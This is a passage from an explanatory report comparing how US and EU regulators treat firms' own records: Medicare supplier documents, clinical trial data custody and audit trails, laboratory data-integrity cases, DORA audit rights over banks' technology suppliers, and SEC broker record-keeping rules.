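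The contractors' medical directors now appeal to doctors directly. In Noridian's *Medical Records* letter to clinicians, revised in October 2024, they explain that the supplier won't be paid if the doctor doesn't send the notes, and that the doctor can't charge for sending them. Medicare can also penalise clinicians who fail to produce records. In the Departmental Appeals Board's *Larona R. Searcy, DAB CR6132* (2022), CMS had revoked the billing privileges of a Mississippi nurse practitioner who could not produce patient records that a contractor requested. Such a penalty doesn't help a supplier that has already delivered the wheelchair.

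### What Medicare lets a supplier prove for itself

Suppliers must keep their documents for seven years, and Medicare accepts many of them as proof of what the supplier did or heard. The examples below come from Noridian's *Standard Documentation Requirements* and, for repairs, from CGS.

| Question | Evidence that Medicare accepts |
|---|---|
| Did the patient need the item? | Notes in the patient's medical record. A supplier's statement is not enough. |
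| Did the item arrive? | The supplier's delivery slip with the patient's signature, or its shipping record linked to the carrier's own record. |
| Did the patient ask for more supplies? | The supplier's record of the request, made before it shipped them. |
| Is the patient still using a rented item? | The supplier's record that the patient confirmed it, or a recent entry in the medical record. |
| Was a repair necessary? | An explanation from the supplier or the doctor. The doctor must also document that the patient still needs the item. |

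Most of these records involve someone else who could contradict them. The patient signs the delivery slip, and Medicare uses the patient's date if the supplier's differs. The record of a refill request is weaker, because the supplier writes it alone and an auditor may never call the patient. Medicare still accepts it if the supplier made it before shipping, but refuses a statement that either the supplier or the patient wrote afterwards. By then the writer may expect a dispute, as the streetcar conductor did when he wrote his accident report.

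### Trial data and the investigator's copy

The *sponsor* of a clinical trial is the organisation responsible for it, usually the drug company that hopes to sell the product. A doctor called the *investigator* runs the trial at each hospital or clinic. The investigator's staff enter the results in an electronic form, which often sits on a server that the sponsor has arranged. So the investigator is responsible for recording most of the data, but the sponsor may hold that data and has a lot of money at stake in the results.

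Drug regulators and the industry agree common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under section 3.16.1 of its guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data collected, "in order to prevent undetectable changes". The sponsor also should not alter anything the investigator or a participant entered unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator agreed to it in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the guideline as final guidance in September 2025 (Galio 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*).

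ICH leaves open how a sponsor should give up exclusive control. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is more specific. Section 6.6 of its *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) requires that inspectors be able to check all the trial data a sponsor holds against a copy the sponsor has never held. A central server does not meet this requirement if the sponsor controls it alone, or if the company running it is not independent of the sponsor. For a server to meet it, the investigator must be able to download a *certified copy* throughout the trial, meaning a copy that a person or a tested automatic process has checked against the original, including the information about when and how each entry was made.

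Suppose a nurse measures a participant's blood pressure as 162 and enters it in the sponsor's system on 3 March. The investigator downloads a certified copy that evening. In June, someone at the sponsor changes the figure to 142 directly in the database and deletes the log entry recording the change. An inspector who saw only the sponsor's system would find a reading of 142 and no sign that it had been changed. By comparing it with the investigator's copy, the inspector can see that the figure was 162 in March, and the hospital's own notes should show which figure is right.

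The sponsor itself can't supply the investigator's copy of the data, because it would then have sole control of the data for a while and could alter them before passing them on. EMA applies this even to the copy that investigators receive at the end of a trial, before they lose access to the database. Investigators should also have time to review that copy, and it should be in a form they can use without advanced technical skills.

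EMA allows the sponsor to replace the independent service provider with other technical measures that prevent sole control, such as an independent tamper-proof ledger that inspectors can use to verify each transaction. The sponsor has to justify and document the choice.

The investigator's copy helps protect against changes by the sponsor, but it can't reveal a change made before the download, and it reveals later changes only if somebody compares the two versions. It also doesn't protect against an investigator who invents a reading, because both copies will contain the invention. ICH leaves that problem largely to the sponsor, whose monitors compare samples of the reported data with hospital records and look for oddities such as results that vary too little. Neither the copy nor the monitoring helps much if the sponsor and investigator collude, and the sponsor usually pays the investigator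 for running the trial.

An independent copy is also reliable only if the software recorded the data correctly. EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) followed inspections in which some sponsors couldn't produce adequate evidence that they, or their software vendors, had tested their systems. Inspectors may now recommend that EMA's scientific committee ignore the affected data when deciding whether to approve a drug. If a vendor won't let inspectors see its test documents, sponsors must not use its system, no matter how many companies use it or how long it has been on the market.

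A trial sponsor has to keep evidence that its system works and show it to an inspector, even if the inspector has not alleged a fault. EMA requires this because serious problems could go unnoticed if inspectors had no access. The rule is close to the opposite of the English presumption that computers work properly, which helped the Post Office in the Horizon cases.

### Audit trails and the word "independently"

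In the blood pressure example, the sponsor had to change the figure and delete a log entry. That entry was part of the *audit trail*, a time-ordered record of who did what in a system, including changes to other records. The main US rule on audit trails for FDA-regulated companies is part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997 and sets conditions for using electronic records in place of paper.

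Section 11.10(e) requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that "independently record" the date and time of entries and of actions that create, modify or delete an electronic record. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let FDA review and copy the trail.

In Part 11, "operator" means the person at the keyboard, not the organisation, so "independently" means only independently of that person. FDA explained in 1997 that the computer should create the audit trail without relying on the operator. A technician who corrects a result, for example, should not also decide whether to log the correction. But the technician's employer may still own both the computer and the audit trail, so section 11.10(e) protects a company against its staff much better than it protects FDA against the company. EMA's section 6.6 deals with the risk from the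 company.

Changes to a record must also "not obscure previously recorded information". If a laboratory's system showed only the latest value, an inspector couldn't tell whether a result had always been 98 or had been 91 until the day before submission. Paper records had a similar convention. Under Medicare's 2020 manual, a doctor correcting a signed certificate had to draw a line through the error, so that the original answer could still be read, and initial and date the correction.

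Keeping the old value also protects honest staff, who can show why they made a correction. Part 11 doesn't itself require a reason for each change, though other FDA rules sometimes do. EMA expects one where applicable, along with the old and new values, the time, and the user's name, role and organisation. Ordinary users should not be able to switch off the audit trail, and if an administrator can, the system should automatically log it when they do.

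ICH allows changes to the audit trail itself only in rare circumstances, such as when the trail accidentally includes a participant's personal details. Even then, the company must log the removal and the reason for it.

EMA also expects companies to read their audit trails, and suggests looking for missing data, unauthorised access, and entries at strange hours, any of which might indicate that someone manipulated the results. Companies should be able to export the whole trail in a form that people can search for patterns across patients and hospitals. FDA has been more relaxed. In 2003 guidance, it said it would use its discretion in enforcing part 11's audit-trail requirement, while continuing to enforce the underlying record-keeping rules.

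### The logs in a hospital

Hospitals keep audit trails too, but US privacy law has weaker requirements for these trails. The security rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, applies to health providers, insurers and some of their contractors. Its audit-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient information. The standard doesn't list the events to record, require the log to keep the old values when data changes, or expressly prohibit administrators from editing the log. A separate standard requires hospitals to protect patient information itself from improper alteration.

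This lets a hospital choose a system that suits its size and risks. A small clinic could comply with a fairly simple log that somebody reviews regularly. The log would help the clinic catch a receptionist looking up a neighbour's test results, but it would be much less useful to a patient who suspected the clinic of rewriting the notes after a botched operation, because the clinic might also be able to rewrite the log.

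The federal certification programme for health-record software is stricter about tampering. Certification is voluntary for developers, but many hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. The criterion titled "Auditable events and tamper-resistance" (45 CFR 170.315(d)(2)) requires the software to record actions involving health information by default. If the software allows users to turn the log off, it must limit which users can do so and record the change. It must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must be able to detect whether someone has altered the log.

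The software must block changes to the log, but someone with direct access to the underlying database might be able to bypass the health-record software. The detection requirement is meant to catch changes made that way. But certification tests what a product can do, and the hospital controls how it sets up the product and who looks at the alerts. The criterion also doesn't require anyone outside the hospital to hold a copy of the log, although EMA does require this for trials.

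In December 2025 the US health department proposed a deregulatory rule, known as HTI-5, that would remove or revise more than half of the certification programme's criteria. The audit-log criterion stays in force unless a final rule amends it. If the department did drop it, HIPAA's general standard would still apply, but that standard does not require software to detect an altered log. By contrast, in January 2025 the same department had proposed more detailed logging duties under HIPAA.

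### Laboratories whose studies regulators threw out

The most drastic refusals have involved generic medicines. A company that wants to sell a generic usually has to show that the drug reaches the bloodstream at about the same rate and to the same extent as the original. It often hires a contract laboratory, which gives both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures the drug in their blood. The applicant therefore pays the laboratory that produces almost all of the evidence, and regulators routinely accept this arrangement.

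In September 2021, FDA told drug companies that it would no longer accept studies from two Indian laboratories, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab, because of concerns about the integrity of their data. It had found anomalies in the results and problems at the laboratories. Blood levels of a drug normally vary widely between volunteers, which makes convincing results hard to invent. Companies that had relied on the studies had to repeat them elsewhere. EMA reviewed the medicines Synchron had tested for the European market and in May 2022 recommended suspending around 100 of them.

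In a later, larger case, Spanish inspectors found irregularities in study data at Synapse Labs, a laboratory in Pune, along with inadequate documentation and computer systems for managing the data. EMA recommended in December 2023 that countries suspend the medicines whose approval depended on Synapse's work, and confirmed this in March 2024 after some of the companies asked it to reconsider. Only 35 of the roughly 400 medicines reviewed had enough evidence from other sources to stay on the market. For the rest, companies had to supply new evidence to get the suspension lifted, though national authorities could delay suspending a medicine that patients critically needed.

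EMA had no evidence that the medicines tested by Synapse were harmful or ineffective, and many probably worked. But it didn't have to prove that the data for each medicine were false. Once inspectors had good reason to distrust the laboratory's records as a whole, each company had to show that its own product was equivalent to the original. Maximum Comfort was in a similar position, since CIGNA never had to prove that any particular patient could manage without a wheelchair.

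Medicare and EMA refuse these records for different reasons, and a company needs to know which reason applies to it. Medicare discounts a supplier's statement because the supplier wrote it and may have slanted it from the start. Medicare still wouldn't pay based on the statement if the supplier put it on a tamper-proof ledger the same day. EMA objects to keeping data on a sponsor's server because the sponsor could change it later. An independent copy resolves that objection, even if the same people keep writing the records.

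At Synapse, an independent copy of the records would have exposed staff who altered results after recording them, but not staff who entered false results from the start. New data from another laboratory would solve the problem in either case, so EMA could protect patients without first finding out which had happened.

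## What evidence may a bank accept from its technology suppliers?

When EMA stopped trusting Synapse Labs, drug companies could repeat their studies at another laboratory. A bank regulator who doubts a cloud company's account of a failure can't have the failure repeated, and the bank will probably still need that company's servers the next day. European financial law therefore lets banks keep using their suppliers' records, but gives banks and regulators rights to check them.

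*Operational resilience* is a firm's ability to keep its services running through technical failures, cyberattacks and other disruptions. Suppose a small savings bank runs its card payments on a cloud company's servers, and the payments stop for three hours. The bank can see when they stopped and restarted, but only the cloud company can see that one of its engineers installed a faulty update a few minutes before they stopped, and whether anybody had tested it. The bank's regulator needs the cloud company's evidence too, because the same update could stop payments at a hundred other banks.

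The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, has applied since January 2025 to most kinds of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crypto companies. A bank that hands work to a supplier remains fully responsible for complying with the law, so the savings bank can't satisfy its regulator by blaming the cloud company. The regulator will want to see several kinds of record.

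| Record | Who writes it | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of technology contracts | The bank | The bank's regulator |
| Records of a service that supports a critical function | The supplier | The bank, an auditor it appoints, and its regulator |
| Certificate or audit report on the supplier | An outside body that the supplier hires, or the supplier's internal auditors | The bank, which must assess it before relying on it |
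| Report on a major incident | The bank, or a company it pays to report | The bank's regulator, which passes details to EU authorities |
| Logs of the bank's systems | Software that the bank or its supplier runs | The bank and its regulator |
| Records of a supplier on the EU's critical list | The supplier | An EU authority, as well as those with rights under the contract |

### The register

The bank must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and mark the ones that support a "critical or important function". DORA defines this broadly as a function whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. Card payments would qualify. The bank must send its regulator a summary of the register at least once a year, provide the full register on request, and tell the regulator when it plans a new contract for a critical or important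 function.

The bank decides which functions are critical, and the strictest contract terms apply only to those. A bank that wants to avoid an argument with a supplier therefore has a reason to classify a function as less critical than it is. The regulator can see the classification in the register and challenge it, but will have more trouble noticing a contract that the bank left out of the register. American regulators have the same difficulty with loan applications that a lender never registered.

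Still, a bank has less reason to falsify a list of its suppliers than an account of its own mistakes. Regulators also combine the yearly summaries to work out which suppliers the whole financial system depends on, and one bank's omission would rarely change the result.

### Audit rights in the contract

DORA places most of its duties on the bank, so the bank's regulator gets access to the supplier's records largely through the bank's contract. For a critical function, Article 30 requires the contract to grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, any auditor it appoints, and its regulator. They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. After the Tuesday outage, the savings bank's auditor could visit the cloud company, read the record of the update and look for the test that should have preceded it.

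Cloud companies often keep many customers' data on the same machines, so one bank's audit could expose another's information. Where an audit would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on a different form of assurance instead of an audit. DORA doesn't specify the alternative, which leaves a reluctant supplier room to bargain.

The supplier must also cooperate if the bank carries out a *threat-led penetration test*, in which specialists attack live systems as real criminals would. These tests produce evidence that the supplier did not write, because the testers know what they did and when. The bank can look for each intrusion in the supplier's logs, and if one is missing, either the logging or the monitoring failed. This comparison is one of the few practical ways to discover that a log is incomplete, although it works only for events that the testers staged. DORA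 requires the tests only of firms that regulators select, which probably wouldn't include a savings bank with 60 staff.

The 2025 Risk.net article *Dora delay leaves EU banks fighting for their audit rights* reported that banks were having trouble getting suppliers to accept audits. The EU had not yet announced which suppliers it considered critical. A head of cyber risk at a global bank called DORA "slightly too early for its time".

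The word "critical" may have added to the confusion. A bank's audit rights depend on whether the function a supplier performs is critical to that bank. The EU's list names suppliers that are critical to the financial system, and a supplier on it also faces inspections by EU authorities. The savings bank needed audit rights over the company running its card payments whether or not that company would appear on the list.

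A bank whose supplier refuses these terms is supposed to find another. Its contracts must also allow it to leave if the arrangement prevents its regulator from supervising it effectively. But moving a payment system can take years and there are only a few large cloud companies, so a small bank's threat to leave may not worry its supplier much.

### How far a certificate counts

Sending auditors to a data centre is expensive, and suppliers would rather send a document. This may be a certificate, in which an outside body confirms that the supplier meets a standard such as ISO 27001 for information security, or an audit report, which describes what the auditors examined and found. The supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor, as the mortgage servicers did with the consultants who reviewed their foreclosures, and has a large say in which systems the auditor examines.

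Article 8 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), a binding technical standard under DORA, sets the current rules on what evidence a bank may use for critical functions. The bank can use its own audits or those of an auditor it appoints. Where appropriate, it can also use certificates, audit reports that the supplier provides, and audits shared with other customers. However, it "shall not over time rely solely on" the certificates and the supplier's reports.

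The phrase "over time" weakens this limit, because the standard sets no deadline for doing anything more. A bank could rely on a certificate this year and perhaps next year too. The phrase was already in the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. The authority replaced those guidelines in September 2026, but the new ones cover services other than technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The 2024 standard therefore applies to cloud contracts.

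The standard is stricter about which documents a bank can use at all. It sets eight conditions:

- The bank is satisfied with the supplier's audit plan.
- The certificate or report covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified, and the relevant legal requirements.
- The bank assesses the contents thoroughly and checks that they are not out of date.
- Future versions will also cover the key systems and controls.
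- The bank is satisfied that the certifier or auditor is competent.
- The work followed recognised professional standards and tested whether the key controls operate effectively.
- The contract lets the bank ask for other relevant systems to be included, at reasonable intervals.
- The contract lets the bank carry out its own audits, alone or with other customers.

Suppose the cloud company sends the savings bank a report on its data centres in Dublin and Frankfurt, but the bank's backup system is in Paris. The report may be accurate, but it isn't evidence about the backup. The bank can ask the company to include Paris next time or send its own auditor there. The condition about effective operation addresses another common gap, because some audit reports assess only how a control is designed. A rule that two engineers must approve every update is a good design, but the bank needs to know whether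 two engineers actually approved each one.

A bank may use a supplier's own account as evidence. The European Commission lists "self-certifications" among the tools a bank should use to assess a supplier's performance, whereas Medicare's contractors don't count a wheelchair supplier's records as part of the medical record. The rules probably differ because Medicare can check the doctor's notes, while nobody outside a cloud company keeps notes on what its engineers do. A rule that excluded the company's records would therefore leave the bank with little to examine. DORA instead gives the bank a right to test those records, and the protection depends heavily on whether anyone uses that right.

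### What pooled audits add

In a *pooled audit*, several customers of the same supplier inspect it together or appoint someone to inspect it for them. Groups of European banks and insurers audited large cloud companies this way before DORA applied.

In a pooled audit, the customers choose the auditor and decide what to examine, which is the main advantage over a supplier's own audit report. They also share the cost, which makes it easier to hire people who understand the technology. When a service is technically complex, DORA requires a bank to verify that its auditors have the right skills, and a small bank may have nobody on staff who has them. The supplier benefits too, because it can deal with one team of auditors instead of a separate team from each customer.

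A pooled audit is best at examining what the customers have in common. If the savings bank had set up its account badly and left its backup switched off, auditors inspecting the shared data centres would probably miss the mistake, so the bank has to check its own settings separately.

### Incident reports and logs

Banks must record all their technology incidents and report the major ones. Each bank decides which are major, using criteria such as how many customers an incident affected, how long it lasted, what data was lost and what it cost. The bank sends its regulator an initial notice, at least one intermediate report if the situation changes, and a final report once it has found the root cause and can replace its estimates with actual figures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on incident reporting, adopted that October, specifies what each must contain.

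Like the railway in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, the bank is writing an account of its own accident. It can hardly hide a payment outage, because customers will notice that their cards don't work. It could more easily hide corrupted data that no customer has noticed, or play down its part in causing an outage.

When a supplier is at fault, the bank may not know the cause of the incident. The contract must require the supplier to help, free or at a price agreed beforehand, but the bank will often have to repeat what the supplier tells it. If 40 banks report the same outage, the regulator can compare 40 separate records of when payments stopped, but the banks' explanations may all come from the same email from the cloud company. In that case, their agreement would not be evidence that the explanation is correct.

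DORA lets a bank outsource its incident reporting, though the bank remains responsible for the report. The provision doesn't rule out using the supplier whose service failed. This matters because third parties caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual report on DORA incidents (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires banks to log day-to-day activity, including access to systems, changes to them and network traffic. Banks must protect the logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, in storage and in transit. They must also be able to detect a failure of the logging system. This helps with completeness, because a gap caused by a failure can otherwise look like a period of no activity.

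The logging rules are designed mainly to help banks catch intruders, who may delete logs to hide what they did. Article 12 does not require anyone outside the bank to hold a copy of the logs, whereas EMA does require an outside copy of trial data. Like FDA's audit-trail rule, Article 12 therefore does little to protect a regulator against the firm that keeps the log.

### Inspecting the largest suppliers directly

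If one cloud company serves thousands of financial firms, it makes little sense for each firm's regulator to investigate it separately. DORA gives this job to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions across the EU. Together they designate the suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, considering how many important institutions depend on each supplier and how hard it would be to replace. Each designated supplier then has one of the three authorities as its *Lead Overseer*.

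EU regulators designated 19 technology suppliers for oversight in 2025, according to *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* (Sikder, 2026). The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The Lead Overseer can obtain the supplier's records without a contract. It can demand documents such as security audits and incident reports, take certified copies of data, and question the supplier's representatives. Its inspectors can enter the premises and seal records for as long as the inspection requires. Sealing stops the supplier from altering records before the inspectors read them, but it can't restore anything the supplier has already deleted.

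A supplier that refuses access faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about half a percent of a year's turnover. A very profitable company might pay that to keep something damaging private, though the overseer would normally publish the penalty.

The penalties do not apply to a supplier that cooperates with the inspection but rejects the recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. The Lead Overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation, and as a last resort national regulators can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts. DORA therefore gives regulators stronger powers to obtain evidence from these suppliers than to make them act on it.

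The Lead Overseer's reach is also weaker outside the EU. Banks can keep using a designated foreign supplier only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, but the engineers who made a crucial change, and their records of it, may still be abroad. Inspecting premises there requires the supplier's consent, and the foreign authorities must not object. Otherwise the Lead Overseer has to work from the facts and documents it has. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the list included some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

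### The 2026 statement on frontier AI

On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities issued a joint statement about *frontier AI models*, the most capable models available or in development. The statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), is mainly about the risk that attackers could use these models to find and exploit software flaws faster than banks can fix them. The authorities encourage banks to keep an up-to-date inventory of their technology, including AI components, to move from periodic to continuous monitoring, and to prepare for several systems failing at once. They also tell national regulators to make sure that banks' boards take the risk seriously and fund the necessary work.

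An annex suggests measures such as comprehensive logging, more frequent security tests, and checks on the whole supply chain. It states that it adds no requirements, so a regulator who wants to compel a bank to act has to rely on DORA itself.

The statement imposes no new legal duties on AI developers either, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Frontier AI and DORA*. But Goodwin expects banks to question developers more closely about how they govern model development, how their models can fail, and which subcontractors they depend on. A bank that uses a hosted AI model for a critical function would generally need the Article 30 audit rights anyway, since DORA's definition of technology services covers most ongoing digital services.

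Certificates may be less useful for AI services. A report on a data centre can stay relevant for a year, but a developer may replace the model behind a service several times in that period. The bank would then have to work out whether the report still describes the service it is using, and the condition that a report must not be out of date could become much harder to meet.

As Lead Overseers, the European Supervisory Authorities have also asked relevant critical suppliers how they manage the new risks, and expect to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations. At a conference on DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that they expected specialist AI developers to come under direct oversight too, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

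A designated developer would have to open its records to financial inspectors, as Amazon and Microsoft do. But the inspectors would be assessing the risk its technology poses to financial firms, and would have no general mandate to investigate the safety of its models.

### The British version

The UK has similar rules for banks and a separate regime for critical suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, accepts certificates and pooled audits. For important outsourcing, it expects a bank to judge whether a certificate contains adequate information, rather than assume that having one is sufficient evidence. This expectation is supervisory guidance, whereas the EU's limit on certificates is binding law.

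A 2023 Act lets the UK Treasury designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, and the regulators' rules for them took effect in January 2025. A designated supplier must report its own serious incidents to the regulators as well as to the firms affected. In the EU, DORA instead requires the bank to report to regulators, and the bank may be passing on the supplier's explanation without being able to check it. British regulators can also give a designated supplier binding directions, while the EU's Lead Overseer can only recommend changes.

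### Can a small bank use its audit rights?

The savings bank with 60 staff has the same formal right to inspect the cloud company as the largest bank in Europe. DORA makes an exception only for *microenterprises*, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. They can agree to delegate their audit rights to an independent third party that the supplier appoints. Very few banks are small enough to qualify.

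The savings bank is unlikely to inspect a large cloud company alone. It would have to pay specialists to examine systems that its own staff may not understand, and it has little influence if the company is uncooperative. DORA lets the bank decide how often to audit according to risk, so it doesn't have to send a team every year. It will probably read the certificates carefully and join a pooled audit if it can. If the company is on the EU's critical list, the bank's regulator must also tell the bank about the risks identified in the Lead Overseer's recommendations.

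Some small banks, including many savings and cooperative banks, jointly own the company that runs their systems, so they can also influence it as shareholders. The European Commission's standard still requires them to treat it as a supplier and audit it. Joint ownership makes access easier, but gives the banks a reason to be lenient, since they would have to pay for any improvements.

A small bank may be worse placed with a specialist supplier than with Amazon. Suppose 30 small banks in one country, and no large ones, use the same loan software. If the software company serves only that country and its customers operate only there, DORA exempts it from designation, so no Lead Overseer will inspect it. There is also no large customer to organise an audit. The 30 banks could arrange a pooled audit, and together they would have real bargaining power because they may be most of the company's business.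 If none of them takes the initiative, their audit rights will go unused and their evidence will be mainly what the software company chose to send.

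## When do regulators accept a firm's own records?

The rules for mortgages, medical care and bank technology all require firms to keep records about themselves, but they differ in how much a firm can prove with those records. The table below has two columns for health because Medicare's rules deal mainly with who wrote a record, while drug regulators focus on who could change it.

| | US mortgages | Medicare equipment | Clinical trials in Europe | EU bank technology |
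|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the record prove? | The borrower's income, assets and debts | The patient needed the item | What happened to the participants | The supplier's service is secure and reliable |
| Who may write it? | Mainly someone other than the borrower, lender or broker | The patient's doctors and other clinicians | The investigator's staff and the participants | The bank, the supplier, or an auditor that either one hires |
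| Who may hold it? | The lender | The clinician, with copies for the supplier | The sponsor, but not under its sole control | The bank or the supplier |
| What exposes a change? | The employer's or tax authority's own copy | The clinic's own copy | The investigator's copy and the audit trail | Protected logs and audits |
| Who may inspect it? | The lender's regulator | Medicare's contractors | Drug inspectors | The bank, its auditor and its regulator |
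| What follows if it fails? | The lender can't count the income | Medicare refuses payment or takes it back | Regulators may disregard the data or suspend the drug | The bank must fix the problem or, at worst, leave the supplier |

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to disregard what anyone with a stake in the outcome writes, as the mortgage rule does with an underwriter's guess about income. This is easy when an employer or a clinic has already made a record for its own reasons, but it doesn't work for a cloud outage that only the cloud company's engineers saw.

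Drug regulators can't exclude the sponsor from a trial it organises, so they divide control of the data between the sponsor and the investigator. When one firm holds the only copy, a regulator can still require an audit trail that makes changes visible.

DORA depends mostly on giving outsiders a right to test, through audits and staged attacks.

The rules for American stockbrokers have not moved towards a system in which an outsider holds every important record, although these four remedies could easily be seen as steps in that direction.

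### Records that nobody can rewrite

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required stockbrokers to preserve their records since 1948, under Rule 17a-4. Brokers must keep the daily record of their trades for six years and their business correspondence for three. The current text is in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), under the title *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. Investigators may use these records to show that a broker cheated a customer, so a dishonest broker has a reason to edit them.

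In 1997 the SEC let brokers store the records electronically, but only in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format. The industry calls this WORM, for "write once, read many". Officials were thinking of optical disks such as CD-ROMs. In 2003 they accepted combinations of hardware and software that prevented overwriting, and in 2019 they accepted software alone.

WORM storage didn't require outside custody. A broker could own the disks and keep them in its own building.

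The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gave brokers the option of using an ordinary, editable system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The system must also be able to re-create the original record. The commissioners approved the option unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Gives Brokers More Flexibility on Electronic Recordkeeping* (2022).

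Suppose a broker's record shows that a customer bought 1,000 shares at $20.10 on Monday, and an employee changes the price to $20.40 on Thursday. WORM storage keeps Monday's version unchanged. With an audit trail, the system can display $20.40, but it must still be able to produce the $20.10 version and identify the employee who changed the price.

The SEC's main reason was that WORM storage had become a second archive that many brokers maintained only to satisfy the rule. Their working systems updated constantly, while the WORM archive held snapshots that were hard to search. Even examiners usually received records from the working systems. SEC staff asked for the WORM version only when they suspected someone had altered a record.

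Examiners rarely needed the WORM copy, but when they did, it was for the purpose it was meant to serve. The SEC's argument therefore depends on whether the audit trail can produce the original record just as reliably. It probably can when a single employee is tampering with records, but it may not when the firm's management is, because the rule doesn't require anyone outside the firm to hold a copy of the trail.

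Many brokers wanted a looser rule, and trade associations had petitioned in 2017 for one like the US futures regulator's, which asks for "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because that standard set no "specific and testable outcome". An examiner can pick an altered record and ask for the original, but can't check as directly whether a firm's controls are appropriate. The Financial Services Institute, one of the petitioners, objected that the audit trail itself dictated technology and would hinder innovation.

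SIFMA, a large Wall Street trade group, doubted that systems could always reproduce every version of a record. In a partial concession, the SEC dropped the words "interim iterations" and explained that the audit trail covers the final records its rules require, not drafts. For example, a broker must keep a daily record of its trades but needn't preserve each version of that record as trades come in. This saves firms a lot of storage. It also means that if someone enters a false price before the daily record is final, the system will preserve that false price as part of the "original".

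### The outsider with a key

From 1997, a broker that kept records only in electronic form had to appoint a third party with access to its system. The third party promised in writing to download the records for regulators if the broker failed to do so, but didn't have to store them itself.

In 2021 the SEC proposed replacing this outsider with a senior officer of the broker. Firms had complained that the arrangement was outdated and that giving an outsider access exposed their customers' data to leaks and cyberattacks. NCC Group, a security company, replied that the outsider gave brokers "a clear incentive for full cooperation", since regulators had another way to get the records. 17a-4, LLC, which sold the service, said its regular meetings with clients helped them understand their own archives. 17a-4, LLC had business to lose, but NCC Group's point about incentives is sound.

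The SEC decided to let a broker appoint either an unaffiliated third party or a *designated executive officer*, a senior manager who can provide the records. SIFMA had called it unrealistic to expect a senior person to know every password, so the executive can name two deputies and three technical specialists. The executive remains responsible for what they do.

An executive is a reasonable substitute for a third party when the broker is disorganised, or when it is failing and has too few staff left to answer requests. An executive is a much weaker substitute when the managers want to withhold the records, because the executive is one of those managers. Neither an executive nor a third party promises that the records are true, so either could hand over a false record without breaking the promise.

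Many brokers now store records on a cloud company's servers, which is a limited form of outside custody. A company that holds a broker's records must normally promise the SEC that it will open them to examination and supply complete copies. Cloud companies said they couldn't, because the broker controlled access to the records. The 2022 amendments let them promise instead to help "within [their] ability" and not to obstruct the examination, provided that the broker can reach the records without them. In October 2025 SIFMA, the industry's trade group, asked the SEC to abolish the promise in its *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*. A cloud company that can't read the files on its servers is a poor check on the broker, because it can't tell whether files are inaccurate or missing.

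### Movement in both directions

The SEC has recently proposed more outside control in one area and less in another. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body jointly run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades across the American stock and options markets. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that a November 2026 plan would put the database under direct federal oversight.

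A month earlier, the SEC had proposed letting investment advisers hold their clients' crypto assets themselves (Shaw, 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*). Advisers ordinarily have to use a *qualified custodian*, such as a bank. *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), an opinion piece by a bitcoin owner, describes the conditions. The adviser would have to determine in writing every quarter that no qualified custodian was available. Two people would have to authorise each transaction, and an outside accountant would report on the adviser's controls.

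This SEC proposal concerns assets more than records, but it shows what the agency would accept in place of an outside custodian. Clients would receive the address of their holdings on the blockchain, a public ledger, and could check the balance without relying on the adviser. The ledger would show that the coins were there, but not who else could move them. The adviser would also decide whether a custodian was available.

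Regulators don't always move towards outside custody. In 2023, EMA published its demand for an independent copy of trial data, while brokers became able to use an executive in place of an outsider. One likely reason for the difference is that a stock trade also appears in the other party's books, whereas a participant's blood pressure on a given morning may appear only in the trial's own records.

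### What can stand in for independence

A regulator that leaves records with the firm can use several other protections, and each has a blind spot.

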